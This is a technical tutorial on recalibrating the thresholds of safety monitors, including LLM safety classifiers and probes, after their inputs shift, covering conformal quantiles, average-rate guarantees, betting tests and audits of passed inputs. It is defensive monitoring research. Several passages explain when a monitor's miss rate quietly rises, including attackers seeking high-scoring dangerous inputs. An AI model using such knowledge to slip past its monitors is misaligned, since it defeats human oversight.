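# Resetting a monitor's threshold after its inputs change: sliding windows and cumulative statistics

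## How a monitor's threshold is set and what a shift in its inputs does to it

A threshold monitor decides which of an AI system's inputs go to a human reviewer. It gives each input a score and compares the score with a cut-off, the threshold. Inputs on the wrong side of the threshold go to the reviewer, and the AI system handles the rest on its own. Operators concerned with safety set the threshold so that the monitor misses no more than a stated share of the dangerous inputs, and they compute it from examples that reviewers have already labelled. When the inputs change, the old examples no longer resemble the new inputs. The threshold is then wrong, and the monitor misses a larger share of the dangerous inputs than the operator promised until enough new examples have come in to correct it. Researchers have proposed several ways to shorten this period, and most of them consist of choosing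 which old examples to keep.

In the usual example, a classifier has learned to tell the brain scans of healthy people from those of people with Alzheimer's disease. It can give only those two answers, so a scan from a patient with some other disease will get one of them, possibly with high confidence. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) puts a monitor in front of such a classifier and sends the unfamiliar scans to a doctor. Other unfamiliar inputs have reached the wrong software. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) mentions chest radiographs that end up in software meant for photographs of the back of the eye. Inputs like these, which are unlike anything in the training data, are called out-of-distribution inputs.

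A safety monitor on a language model uses the same threshold arithmetic as the medical monitor, but it looks for harmful requests or answers instead of strange images. A second model, such as the safety classifier Llama Guard, reads the conversation and outputs a probability that it is safe. If that probability falls below the threshold, the system can halt the answer or call in a reviewer. Other monitors, called probes, read the language model's internal activations and need less computation. *D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that production systems such as Google's Gemini increasingly use probes.

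### The threshold as a quantile

In both cases a higher score means that the input looks more normal. Inputs that score at or below the threshold λ go to review and the rest pass, so a higher λ is stricter. For a given λ, the miss rate is the share that pass among inputs the monitor should flag, and the pass rate is the share that pass among normal inputs.

Operators usually want a firm limit on the miss rate and will accept some needless reviews. A false suspicion of cancer, for example, leads to another examination, while a missed cancer can kill (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025, *ASAT*). The target, α, is the highest miss rate the operator will accept, and is commonly set to 5%.

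The names of these rates mean different things in different papers. Papers on out-of-distribution inputs count the normal inputs as the "positives", so they call the miss rate the false positive rate (FPR) and the pass rate the true positive rate (TPR). Some related work on anomaly detection counts the anomalies as the positives. As Vishwakarma and colleagues point out, a guarantee on the false positive rate in that work applies to the pass rate and doesn't limit the miss rate.

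Raising λ lowers the miss rate but sends more normal inputs to review, so the best threshold is the lowest one that meets the target miss rate, α. Let F(λ) be the share of scores at or below λ, counting only inputs that the monitor should flag. The miss rate is then 1 − F(λ), which is at most α when F(λ) ≥ 1 − α. The smallest λ that satisfies this is by definition the (1 − α) quantile of those scores. With a target of 5%, it is the value that 95% of them do not exceed.

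The formula includes neither the scores of normal inputs nor the ratio of normal to dangerous inputs. Because F isn't known exactly, the operator has to estimate it from relevant examples, meaning labelled inputs that the monitor should have flagged, and add a safety margin for sampling error.

Conformal prediction uses the same kind of quantile to turn a model's scores into sets of possible answers that contain the true answer with a chosen probability, 1 − α. The user scores how badly the true answer fits the model's prediction on each of n labelled examples, then takes the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score as the cut-off (the brackets mean rounding up). The set for a new input includes every answer that scores no higher than the cut-off. The guarantee requires the examples and the new input to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival was equally likely. *A Gentle Introduction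 to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the guarantee depends on this condition because a new score is then equally likely to fall into any gap between the old ones.

A monitor's threshold can be set the same way. With 99 relevant examples and a target of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest of their scores. The next relevant input is equally likely to take any of 100 ranks, five of which are above the threshold, so the chance of a miss is 5%. The counterpart of a miss in conformal prediction is called miscoverage. The argument assumes only that the new input is exchangeable with the examples, which is no longer true when the input comes from after a shift and the examples from before it.

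### A running example

Vishwakarma and colleagues tested their method on a simple simulated stream of 100,000 inputs, one per round. The monitor should flag one input in five. Scores for normal inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 5.5 and standard deviation 4. Scores for inputs that should be flagged are also Gaussian, with mean −6 and the same standard deviation. At round 50,000, their mean jumps to −5 and stays there. The target is 5% throughout.

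The 95% quantile of a Gaussian lies 1.645 standard deviations above its mean, so the correct threshold is −6 + 1.645 × 4 = 0.58 before the jump and −5 + 1.645 × 4 = 1.58 after it. An operator who leaves the threshold at 0.58 will miss every relevant input that scores above it. Because 0.58 is now only 1.395 standard deviations above the mean, that is 8.2% of relevant inputs, up from 5%. A jump of a quarter of a standard deviation, which would be hard to see in a plot of the scores, has raised the number of misses by more than half.

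The table shows this case and some variations on it. All the figures are calculated directly from the simulation's settings, for a monitor that has the exact distributions, so they leave out the sampling error that a real operator has to allow for.

| Situation | Threshold | Miss rate | Pass rate | Misses per 1,000 inputs | Flags per 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | 0.58 | 5.0% | 89.1% | 10 | 277 |
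| Flaggable mean rises to −5, old threshold | 0.58 | 8.2% | 89.1% | 16 | 271 |
| Flaggable mean rises to −5, corrected threshold | 1.58 | 5.0% | 83.6% | 10 | 321 |
| Flaggable mean falls to −7, old threshold | 0.58 | 2.9% | 89.1% | 6 | 282 |
| Normal mean falls from 5.5 to 5 | 0.58 | 5.0% | 86.5% | 10 | 298 |
| Two inputs in five need flagging | 0.58 | 5.0% | 89.1% | 20 | 446 |

### Which shifts matter

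The changes in the last two rows of the table leave the guarantee intact. If normal inputs look stranger, reviewers get more work but the miss rate doesn't change. Vishwakarma and colleagues confirmed this in a variant of their simulation where only the normal scores shifted, from a mean of 5.5 to 5. Their method behaved as it had without a shift, except that fewer normal inputs passed.

A change in the mix of normal and dangerous inputs also leaves the miss rate unchanged, but it can expose people to more misses. When the share of inputs that need flagging doubles from one in five to two in five, the monitor still misses 5% of them, but that is now 20 misses per 1,000 inputs instead of 10. An operator who cares mainly about the number of misses should choose a lower target miss rate when dangerous inputs become common, because the threshold rule does not adjust for the change.

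A change in the mix *within* the dangerous inputs can change the miss rate. Suppose that harmful requests come in two equally common kinds, and that the monitor misses 1% of one kind and 9% of the other, or 5% overall. If the harder kind grows to three quarters of the total, the miss rate rises to 7%, even though neither kind has changed. This is a shift among the inputs that the monitor should flag, and it moves the quantile.

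The effect of such a shift depends on its direction. When dangerous inputs start to look more normal, their scores rise towards and past the threshold, and the guarantee fails. When they start to look less normal, the old threshold is stricter than it needs to be. In the table's fourth row, the miss rate falls to 2.9%, well within the target, and the operator could lower the threshold to −0.42 to avoid needlessly reviewing about 32 normal inputs in every 1,000. These extra reviews cost money and try people's patience, but the operator can correct the threshold without urgency.

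The size of a shift is a poor guide to whether the monitor's guarantee still holds. A standard measure of size is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Moving the mean from −6 to either −5 or −7 gives a distance of 0.10, but only the move to −5 breaks the guarantee.

Harmful shifts of this kind are easy to build. Vishwakarma and colleagues tested one on real images, using a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The unfamiliar inputs were at first handwritten digits, house numbers and textures. Halfway through the test, they replaced these with photographs of other objects and of scenes, most of which resemble the training images far more closely.

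People who send inputs to a language model have their own reasons to change them. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) lists several kinds of shift: new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), kinds of harmful behaviour missing from the labelled data, and inputs from fields new to the model. An attacker trying to get past the monitor is in effect looking for dangerous inputs with high scores. There is little reason to expect such shifts to be harmless as often as harmful.

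An operator won't notice the problem from the review queue either. In the running example, the monitor flags 277 inputs per 1,000 before the jump and 271 after it, so an operator who watched only the workload would see it fall slightly. The extra misses are among the inputs that passed, which nobody checks unless the operator has arranged for it.

Shifts can also be abrupt or gradual. A new hospital scanner or a jailbreak posted online can change the inputs overnight. The moment of an abrupt change is called a change point, and in the running example it is round 50,000. Examples from before the change point are misleading and those from after it are useful, so the difficulty is finding it. If the mean had instead moved steadily from −6 to −5, the miss rate at the old threshold would have been 6.4% halfway through and reached 8.2% only at the end. A gradual shift gives the operator more time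 to respond, but the remedy is less clear because each example is only slightly more out of date than the next, with no single date at which they become useful.

### Why a threshold fixed before deployment is not enough

Developers traditionally set the threshold using only normal inputs, because these are plentiful before deployment and dangerous inputs are scarce. They pick the threshold that 95% of normal inputs pass and leave it there. This fixes the pass rate for normal inputs, but the miss rate depends on how much the scores of normal and dangerous inputs overlap, which the developers have not measured.

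*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a public benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs, includes the miss rate at this threshold among its standard measures, under the name FPR@95. Vishwakarma and colleagues cite miss rates of 60 to 96% from the benchmark, and Yamada and colleagues cite 32 to 91% for the part that uses CIFAR-10 as the normal data. The low ends differ, presumably because the two ranges cover different selections of methods and data, but both are far above 5%.

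Scores have improved since those results. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, June 2026) compares its own scoring method with 13 older ones on four image benchmarks. With the threshold set to pass 95% of normal inputs, the method's best variant missed 40.1% of unfamiliar inputs on average, against 42.4% for the best older method. The lowest miss rate for any method on any single benchmark was 27.5%. Better scores help, but even the best average miss rate in these tests is about eight times a target of 5%.

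In the running example, the monitor misses fewer relevant inputs because the two distributions lie further apart. The threshold that 95% of normal inputs pass is −1.08, and with it the monitor misses 10.9% of relevant inputs before the jump and 16.4% after. The threshold stays the same however long the monitor runs, because the normal scores it depends on have not changed.

Developers of medical systems know about this gap but do not always have the data to close it. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) describes a brain tumour classifier that refers its least certain cases to a radiologist. Deferring the least certain 5% raised accuracy on the remaining scans from about 96% to 98%. The developers had no atypical or degraded scans for testing, so they present the cut-off as a candidate rather than a validated rule.

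If the developer collects some dangerous inputs in advance and computes the right quantile from them, the threshold works well while the inputs stay the same. The best evidence for this on language models comes from *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026), which tests a very simple monitor with a single threshold, calibrated once on labelled data and applied at every step of the model's output. The alarm sounds the first time the score drops below the threshold, so the monitor misses an unsafe output only if that output's lowest score is at or above the threshold. The quantile argument still applies, with the lowest score of each output in place of the single score of an input.

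In one experiment by Schirmer and colleagues, a verifier model scored each step of solutions to mathematical problems from Claude Haiku 4.5, which got 90% of the problems right, and Mistral-7B, which got 26% right. In other experiments, safety classifiers scored harmful conversations. The researchers mostly calibrated the threshold to limit false alarms, and the false alarm rate stayed close to the target or below it. The single threshold was generally competitive with a more elaborate monitor that trains a separate statistical model for each step, and it raised alarms earlier. The quality of the score mattered a lot. With a classifier trained for the task, the monitor caught nearly all harmful outputs in one collection, while with the general-purpose Llama Guard it caught fewer than 80% in another.

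They also calibrated the threshold to limit misses, but only in the mathematical setting. The miss rate stayed at the target, though a low target caused many false alarms. Their rule for misses matches the conformal one. With 99 unsafe examples and a 5% target, it allows at most four misses among the examples, which puts the threshold just above the 95th smallest score.

All these results assume that the calibration and deployment data come from the same distribution. Schirmer and colleagues state this assumption and report no test on shifted inputs. Their study is good evidence for using a single calibrated threshold in a stable setting, but it doesn't measure how quickly that threshold becomes unreliable when the inputs shift.

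Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested four safety classifiers under five types of shift. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) is more directly relevant to frozen thresholds. It tested thresholds for checking language models' tool calls, the commands a model uses to operate other software. A single fixed threshold met its error target in 14 of 24 test conditions. Violations increased with the total variation distance of the shift, but the correlation was only 0.19. One would expect a weak correlation if the direction of a shift matters as well as its size, although the experiment did not separate the two.

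One could still keep a fixed threshold but make it strict enough to withstand a future shift. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a paper on language models that abstain from doubtful decisions, offers some support for this. The tested rule with the fewest violations used the stricter of two thresholds, one certified on ordinary data and the other on data standing in for a shift. This finding came from a retrospective analysis of the results and still needs to be confirmed on other shifts.

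In the running example, this policy means starting the threshold at 1.58. For the first 50,000 rounds, the monitor then sends about 43 more normal inputs per 1,000 to review than it needs to, but the jump to −5 does no harm. This protects only against the shift the operator foresaw. If the mean then moves from −5 to −4, the miss rate at 1.58 is 8.2% again.

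## Choosing the error guarantee and how to check it

When a monitor's inputs can change, "a 5% miss rate" can mean several things. The operator may guarantee that rate at every moment or only on average, either over the monitor's entire run or over the last week. A monitor can meet one of these guarantees and still fall far short of another.

To state the guarantees, we number only the relevant inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let mₜ be the true miss rate at relevant input t, meaning the probability, given everything that happened before, that this input scores above the current threshold and passes. Let Zₜ be 1 if the input passes and 0 if the monitor flags it. A reviewer who labels the input learns Zₜ, but nobody can observe mₜ, because a single outcome doesn't reveal its probability.

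| Promise | Formula |
|---|---|
| Every moment | mₜ ≤ α for every t |
| Running average since the start | (m₁ + … + mₜ)/t ≤ α for every t |
| Rolling average over the last k | (mₜ₋ₖ₊₁ + … + mₜ)/k ≤ α for every t |
| Long-run frequency | (Z₁ + … + Z_T)/T approaches α as T grows |
| Low cumulative regret | the expected sum of \|mₜ − α\| up to T grows more slowly than T |

The first three promises require the condition to hold for all t at once with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small allowed probability of failure. Statisticians call such a bound time-uniform. It lets the operator check the monitor at any time, including one chosen because the figures look alarming.

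The 5% chance of a miss in the previous section's conformal guarantee is an average over all the sets of examples that the operator might have collected, but the operator has only one set. In the earlier case with 99 relevant examples, a binomial calculation gives a 44% chance that the threshold's true miss rate is above 5%. The safety margin is meant to reduce that chance.

### Why no monitor can keep every moment within the target

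An operator can have the strictest guarantee as long as the inputs stay the same. Yamada and colleagues prove that, for a version of their monitor, once enough relevant examples have come in, the miss rate stays within the target at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. They prove no such guarantee for a stream that shifts. Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, shows that nobody can prove one without assuming something about the shift.

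The proof is about prediction sets, but it applies directly to monitors. A bounded prediction set corresponds to a monitor with a finite threshold, and a set containing every possible answer corresponds to a monitor that flags everything.

1. Take any monitor that uses a finite threshold at relevant input t*. It may compute the threshold from past data in any way it likes. Because the threshold is finite, some score K is so high that the threshold lies below K with probability at least 1 − ε, however small ε is.
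2. Imagine a second world that is identical until just before t*. From t* on, dangerous inputs in this world score above K with probability at least 1 − ε.
3. The monitor has the same data to work with in both worlds, so it sets its threshold in the same way.
4. In the second world, therefore, the miss rate at t* is at least 1 − ε, with probability at least 1 − ε. A small enough ε breaks the promise for any target below 100% and any δ below 1.

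In the running example, suppose the mean score of dangerous inputs jumped from −6 to 10 instead of to −5. With the threshold at 0.58, the monitor would miss 99% of dangerous inputs until it had labels to learn from. Faster learning would shorten this period, but it can't protect against the first input after the jump, which the monitor has to judge before any label from the new distribution exists.

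The proof requires that the shift can be arbitrarily large. If the operator can foresee the largest shift, the strict fixed threshold described earlier meets the target at every moment. Fang also suggests that limits on the size or frequency of shifts would make the problem easier. A guarantee that covers every moment should therefore state how far the inputs may move, because without such a limit only a monitor that sends everything to review can meet it.

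### Keeping an average within the target

A guarantee on the running average of the miss rates is easier to meet. Even a complete failure at input t adds at most 1 to the sum of the miss rates, so it raises the average by at most 1/t. The average can stay within the target α if the earlier miss rates were low enough. Since a shift may come at any time, the monitor should use a finite threshold at input t only if the sum of the earlier miss rates, plus 1, is at most αt. With a 5% target, it therefore flags all of the first 19 relevant inputs.

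The monitor can't check this condition directly because the true miss rates are unknown. Fang replaces their sum with a certified count of misses, Cₜ, which is the number of observed misses plus an allowance for chance. The difference mₜ − Zₜ averages zero given the past, however the inputs change, so the sum of these differences has no systematic drift. Known time-uniform bounds limit how far such a sum can move from zero. With probability at least 1 − δ, the certified count is at least as large as the sum of the true miss rates at all times.

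The rule then computes a working level, η, which is the miss rate the monitor aims for when it sets its threshold from recent examples:

ηₜ₊₁ = α + γ(αt − Cₜ − B)

Here αt is the number of misses allowed so far, γ is a learning rate and B is a buffer. When the certified count is well below the allowance, the level rises and the threshold falls. When the count gets close to the allowance, the level falls, and if the level is zero or below, the monitor flags everything. If this used plain misses instead of certified ones and had no buffer, it would be adaptive conformal inference, which raises the threshold after each miss and lowers it slightly after each catch.

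The buffer must be at least α/γ − α + c, where c is the most that the certified count can rise in one step. With this buffer, the formula gives a positive level at input t only if Cₜ₋₁ is below αt − c, so even a miss at t leaves the count below αt. If the level is not positive, the monitor flags everything and misses nothing, so the count doesn't change while the allowance grows. Either way, the certified count never exceeds the allowance, and with probability at least 1 − δ, neither does the sum of the true miss rates.

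This caution has the largest effect at the start. When α and δ are both 5%, c is about 15.5 for the most efficient of the three allowances that Fang tests. The monitor therefore flags everything for roughly the first 310 relevant inputs, or 1,550 rounds of the running example.

For a rolling average, the rule subtracts the total at the start of the window from the total at its end. Both totals are uncertain, so the certified count for the window includes two allowances for chance. Before using a finite threshold, the monitor also checks that every later window containing the current input would stay within its limit even if the monitor misses that input.

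The two allowances grow with the time since monitoring began, at least as fast as √t, however short the window is. The number of misses permitted in the window, αk, has to grow faster than they do. It does if the window covers a fixed share of the history, and the loss of efficiency then shrinks like √(log t / t). The window's length can also grow as a smaller power of t, such as t^0.9, provided the exponent is above one half, but the loss then shrinks more slowly. If the window's length is fixed, αk stays constant and the allowances eventually exceed it. With k = 500, for example, the monitor may miss 25 inputs per window, but the two allowances soon total at least 33. The monitor can then meet its guarantee only by using a finite threshold for at most 25 inputs in every 500 and flagging all the others. Fang concludes that a guarantee over a fixed window is useful only for a limited monitoring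 period.

Fang tested the rules on 500 simulated time series of 10,000 steps each, with abrupt changes after steps 4,000 and 7,000 and a target of 5%. He compared them with ordinary conformal prediction calibrated on the latest 1,000 examples. For each average, the table gives the median, over the 500 runs, of the highest value reached. The last column shows how often the certified rule gave no information, which for a monitor means flagging everything.

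| Average | Ordinary conformal | Certified rule | No information: before, between and after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since the start | 7.9% | 3.9% | 16%, 3%, 3% |
| Last half of the history | 10.8% | 2.5% | 46%, 9%, 7% |
| Last t^0.9 steps | 9.8% | 2.1% | 52%, 13%, 10% |
| Last 500 steps | 27.9% | 0.1% | 96%, 96%, 96% |

The certified rules kept every average below 5% in every run. Where the rule for the running average gave a bounded prediction interval, that interval was moderately wider than the one from adaptive conformal inference, typically by 2 to 7%. The running average for adaptive conformal inference peaked at 5.9%. All four figures in the second column describe the same predictions by the same method, and the choice of average alone determines whether the highest error rate is 8% or 28%.

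These rules are harder to use in a monitor than in forecasting because they require counting every miss. A forecaster eventually learns every true value, but a monitor's operator would have to label every input that passed, or estimate the count from a sample and add a larger allowance. Fang does not work out that case.

### What an average lets through

Suppose that the operator in the running example computes the threshold from a sliding window of the latest 5,000 relevant examples. A window of this size calls for a safety margin of about 1.4 percentage points, so before the jump the monitor misses 3.6% of relevant inputs. (These figures and those that follow are calculated from the simulation's settings. They assume that reviewers label every relevant input, and they ignore chance variation and the first rounds, when the window is still filling.)

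By round 50,000, after 10,000 relevant inputs, this monitor has missed 136 fewer than its target allows. If it then broke down completely, it could pass 143 dangerous inputs in a row, over about 700 rounds, and still meet its guarantee, because its running average would not rise above 5%. Such a failure can last longer without breaking the guarantee if the monitor has stayed below its target error rate for longer.

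A long-run frequency can be even less informative. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, describe a method that ignores the data. A monitor built this way would pass everything with probability 5% and flag everything otherwise. Its expected miss rate would be exactly 5% however the inputs change, but it would never behave like a sensible monitor at any given moment.

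This flaw shows up in cumulative regret. Liang and colleagues define regret as the expected sum of the distances between the target and the true rate, conditional on the past data and any coin the method has tossed. When the monitor passes everything, its miss rate is 100%, 95 points above the target. When it flags everything, its miss rate is 0%, 5 points below. Weighting these distances by how often each case occurs gives an expected distance of 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095 per relevant input, so regret grows in proportion to time. This is three times the regret per input of a monitor that keeps its threshold at 0.58 after the jump.

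The gap between the long-run average and the target is never larger than the regret divided by T, so low regret guarantees an average close to the target, but the converse doesn't hold. Regret is therefore better for comparing methods in theory, including those that restart after a change. An operator can't measure it in deployment because it depends on the unobserved mₜ.

For a safety monitor, though, regret has the drawback of counting miss rates below the target the same way as miss rates above it. Over the 100,000 rounds of the running example, the monitor with the 5,000-example window accumulates a regret of about 240. Only about 9 of this comes from the period after the jump when its miss rate is above the target. The rest comes from keeping the miss rate below 5%, as the safety margin is meant to do. An operator who cares mainly about misses should add up only the distances above the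 target and count the needless reviews separately.

### The cost of holding the frequency close to the target

Some methods guarantee the long-run miss frequency on every possible sequence of inputs, even one chosen by an adversary. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, study what is lost by enforcing this guarantee when the inputs never change and it is unnecessary. They require the observed miss frequency to stay within κT^(−β) of the target α at every time T, where κ is a constant and β, between 0 and 1, sets how tight the requirement is. They then count the inputs on which the method's results differ from those of an ideal method whose true miss rate is always exactly α. When both methods apply thresholds to the same score, the expected count equals the regret.

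The smallest achievable count provably grows like √T when β is at most 1/2 and like T^β when β is larger. Learning an unknown distribution already contributes √T to the count, so a loose requirement does not make it grow faster. When β exceeds 1/2, the requirement itself becomes the main contributor, even for a method that knows the distribution.

Even a perfectly calibrated monitor's number of misses varies by chance. Over 10,000 relevant inputs with a 5% target, it varies around 500 with a standard deviation of about 22. With κ = 1, a requirement with β = 1/2 permits a deviation of 100 misses, which such a monitor will almost never reach. With β = 1, the requirement permits a deviation of only one miss, so the monitor has to keep moving away from the correct threshold to offset chance variation.

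Gui and colleagues also give a method that achieves the best possible rate. It follows the ordinary conformal threshold until the next result could break the requirement. It then overrides the threshold, flagging everything if another miss would bring the count too high and passing everything if another catch would bring it too low. In simulations with 250,000 steps, these overrides barely worsened performance at β = 0.3, while at β = 0.7 the loss in performance grew roughly like T^0.7, in line with the theory.

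No safety team would want the second override, which lets dangerous inputs through to raise the miss rate to 5%, and it isn't needed. Gui and colleagues extend their result to requirements with different limits on each side, where the looser limit determines the rate. An operator can therefore set a tight limit on too many misses, set no limit on too few, and still get the √T rate.

### How a long evaluation window hides a violation

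The same problem affects tests of monitors. Yamada and colleagues measure the miss rate by dividing the misses in a stretch of recent rounds by the relevant inputs in it. For their experiments with a shift at round 50,000, they chose a stretch of 50,000 rounds, "for a more optimistic performance metric". A miss rate measured soon after the shift is therefore based mostly on rounds from before it. Their plots still show violations when the new inputs are harder to tell from normal ones, so the miss rate at the worst moment must have been higher than the plotted value.

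In the running example, the average miss rate over the last 50,000 rounds stays below the 5% target even while the true rate is above it. When the jump comes, the true miss rate of the monitor with the 5,000-example window rises from 3.6% to 6.1%. It takes about 8,700 rounds to return to 5%, as new examples gradually replace the old ones. At the end of those rounds, the 50,000-round average is 4.0%. It peaks later at 4.2%, when the monitor is already back within its target.

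| Evaluation window | Highest average after the jump | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 rounds | 5.8% | 0.7 points |
| 10,000 rounds | 5.5% | 0.5 points |
| 20,000 rounds | 4.9% | 0.3 points |
| 50,000 rounds | 4.2% | 0.2 points |

Short windows reveal the violation but are noisy. A 5,000-round window contains only 1,000 relevant inputs, so an average of 5.8% is little more than one standard error above the target. The table assumes that the evaluator knows the truth about every input, as in an experiment. In deployment, if reviewers check one in five of the inputs that passed, they find only about ten misses in 5,000 rounds, and the standard error more than doubles.

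Researchers who simulate the inputs can avoid the dilemma by computing the true miss rate at each round from the known distributions. They can then report its peak and the recovery time, which is the number of rounds until the rate is back within the target. Researchers who use real images or prompts can repeat the experiment many times and average across repetitions at each round, which reduces noise without mixing in rounds from before the shift.

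### Certifying that the monitor has recovered

After a shift, the simplest way to check that the miss rate is back within the target is to test the monitor on freshly labeled inputs. If it catches 59 relevant inputs in a row, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, because a monitor with a miss rate of 5% or more would do this with probability at most 0.95^59, or 4.8%.

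The test is valid only if all the examples come from after the shift and the operator fixed the threshold before collecting them. The examples must also be a fair sample of all relevant inputs, both flagged and passed. The review queue holds only flagged inputs, so a sample taken from it alone contains no misses. In the running example, reviewers who check every input will find 59 relevant ones in about 300 rounds. If they check only one in five of the passed inputs, the operator should also keep only one in five of the flagged ones for this test, and collecting 59 relevant inputs then takes about 1,500 rounds.

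A monitor that has recovered can still easily fail this test. If its true miss rate is 3.6%, it has only an 11% chance of getting through 59 examples without a miss. A larger sample can give the same confidence with some misses, such as one among 93 examples or two among 124. But to have an 80% chance of certifying a monitor whose true rate is 3.6%, the operator needs about 1,400 relevant examples, or 7,000 rounds of complete review, which is almost as long as the recovery itself.

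The operator also can't repeat the test until the monitor passes, because each attempt adds another chance of a wrong pass. If the true miss rate is 5.1%, a monitor wrongly passes a single test of 59 examples 4.6% of the time, but it passes at least one of ten such tests 37% of the time. An operator who wants to check continuously needs a test that accounts for repeated attempts.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, build one from an imaginary series of bets. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets at each relevant input that the miss rate is above the target. The wealth is multiplied each time by

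1 + b(Zₜ − α)

where b is the size of the bet, which the gambler chooses from past results only. With b = 1 and a 5% target, a miss multiplies the wealth by 1.95 and a catch multiplies it by 0.95. As long as the true miss rate stays within the target, the wealth has no tendency to grow, and the probability that it *ever* reaches 1/δ is at most δ. An operator who sounds the alarm when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the monitor's whole lifetime.

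The alarm comes sooner when the violation is worse. If the threshold in the running example stays at 0.58 and the miss rate at 8.2%, the best fixed bet reaches 20 after about 340 relevant inputs, or 1,700 rounds. If the miss rate stays at 6.1% instead, the bet takes about 2,400 relevant inputs, or 12,000 rounds. The sliding-window monitor would be back within its target before then, so the absence of an alarm is poor evidence that there was no violation.

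Both figures assume that the betting starts at the jump. If it started earlier, the gambler may have lost most of the wealth while the monitor was working well, and must first win it back. Timans and colleagues find that the delay can grow with the time before the shift. They shorten it by using only the latest observations (50 in one experiment), but this causes more false alarms if those observations happen to be misleading.

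In that experiment, a classifier of everyday photographs received a growing share of house-number images. The total error rate being tracked included both misses and normal images wrongly flagged. Comparing the running average of the errors with the limit gave too many false alarms. The betting test kept its guarantee but was slower to react. On satellite images whose content changed over the years, it was the fastest of the methods that controlled false alarms.

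To certify recovery, the operator reverses the bet, so that each relevant input multiplies the wealth by 1 + b(α − Zₜ). The wealth now grows when the monitor catches a dangerous input, and reaching 20 shows with 95% confidence that the miss rate is within the target. With the largest permitted bet, b = 1/(1 − α), the wealth reaches 20 after 59 catches in a row, as in the simple test, but a single miss reduces it to zero. With smaller bets, it can still reach 20 after a few misses. With the best fixed bet, certification takes about 120 relevant examples if the true miss rate is 1% and about 1,400 if it is 3.6%. The operator can check the wealth after every example and stop as soon as it reaches 20.

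Timans and colleagues point out that the reversed test is valid only while the distribution stays fixed. The operator has to start it after the change, and the certificate doesn't cover inputs that arrive after the next change. The threshold may rise during the test, since that can only lower the miss rate, but if it falls, the operator has to restart the test.

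## Collecting the labels from which the threshold is computed

Reviewers normally label only the flagged inputs, so the operator learns about every needless review but about none of the misses. Statisticians call this one-sided feedback. In the running example before the jump, reviewers see 190 of the 200 relevant inputs in every 1,000. The other 10 are not flagged, and neither are 713 normal inputs.

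An operator who computes the threshold from flagged inputs alone will push it lower with each update. Suppose the threshold starts at the correct value of 0.58 and the operator resets it to the 95% quantile of the relevant examples in the review queue. The queue holds only the lowest-scoring 95% of relevant inputs, so the new threshold catches 95% of that 95%, and the true miss rate rises to 9.8%. The next update, computed from a new set of flagged examples, raises it to 14.3%. After five updates it is 26.5%, although the miss rate measured on the flagged examples is 5% every time.

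### Auditing the inputs that pass

To find some of the misses, the operator must also send reviewers a random sample of the inputs that the monitor passed. Vishwakarma and colleagues audit each passed input with a fixed probability p (0.2 in their experiments). An audited miss counts as 1/p misses, or five, because on average four others like it went unaudited. A relevant input that the monitor flagged counts once, because reviewers see every flagged input.

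Suppose there are 100 relevant inputs, and the monitor flags 95 and misses 5. The audits may find from none to all five of the misses, and each one found adds five to the estimated number of misses.

| Misses found | Probability | Estimated misses | Divided by all 100 relevant inputs | Divided by labelled relevant inputs | Divided by sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.8% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
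| 1 | 41.0% | 5 | 5.0% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 20.5% | 10 | 10.0% | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 15 | 15.0% | 15.3% | 13.6% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 20 | 20.0% | 20.2% | 17.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 25 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 20.8% |
| Average | | 5 | 5.0% | 5.2% | 4.8% |

The estimated number of misses is often wrong in a single sample, but its average is exactly 5, so it is unbiased. Without the weights, the operator would count an average of one miss among 96 labelled examples and estimate the miss rate at about 1%. The operator can use the same weights for any other threshold by adding up the weights of the relevant examples that score above it.

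The last three columns differ only in what the operator divides by. Vishwakarma and colleagues divide by a count of relevant inputs, which they define in the text as those reviewers have identified, but in the glossary as all those that have arrived. Their proof that the estimate is unbiased works for the glossary's definition, because it includes unaudited misses in the count even though they add nothing to the sum. But an operator can't compute that count, because nobody knows how many misses went unaudited.

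Dividing by the number of labelled relevant inputs overestimates the miss rate by a factor of 1/(1 − (1 − p)m), where m is the true miss rate. This error is in the safe direction, and it is small when the monitor works well. A true rate of 5% comes out as 5.2%, and the 8.2% rate after the jump as 8.8%. At the 99% miss rate of the earlier extreme case, the estimate exceeds 470%.

Yamada and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing by the sum of the weights, which the operator always knows. A flagged relevant input has weight 1, and a passed one has weight 5 with probability one fifth and otherwise 0, so the average weight is 1 in both cases. The sum of the weights therefore estimates the number of relevant inputs, including the misses that nobody saw, and the estimated miss rate can't exceed 100%. The estimated rate is slightly too low in small samples, by about 0.2 points with 100 relevant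 inputs and 0.02 points with 1,000. Despite this bias, Yamada and colleagues can build a time-uniform safety margin, because they prove that each example's weighted deviation from the true miss rate averages zero.

### What a low audit rate costs

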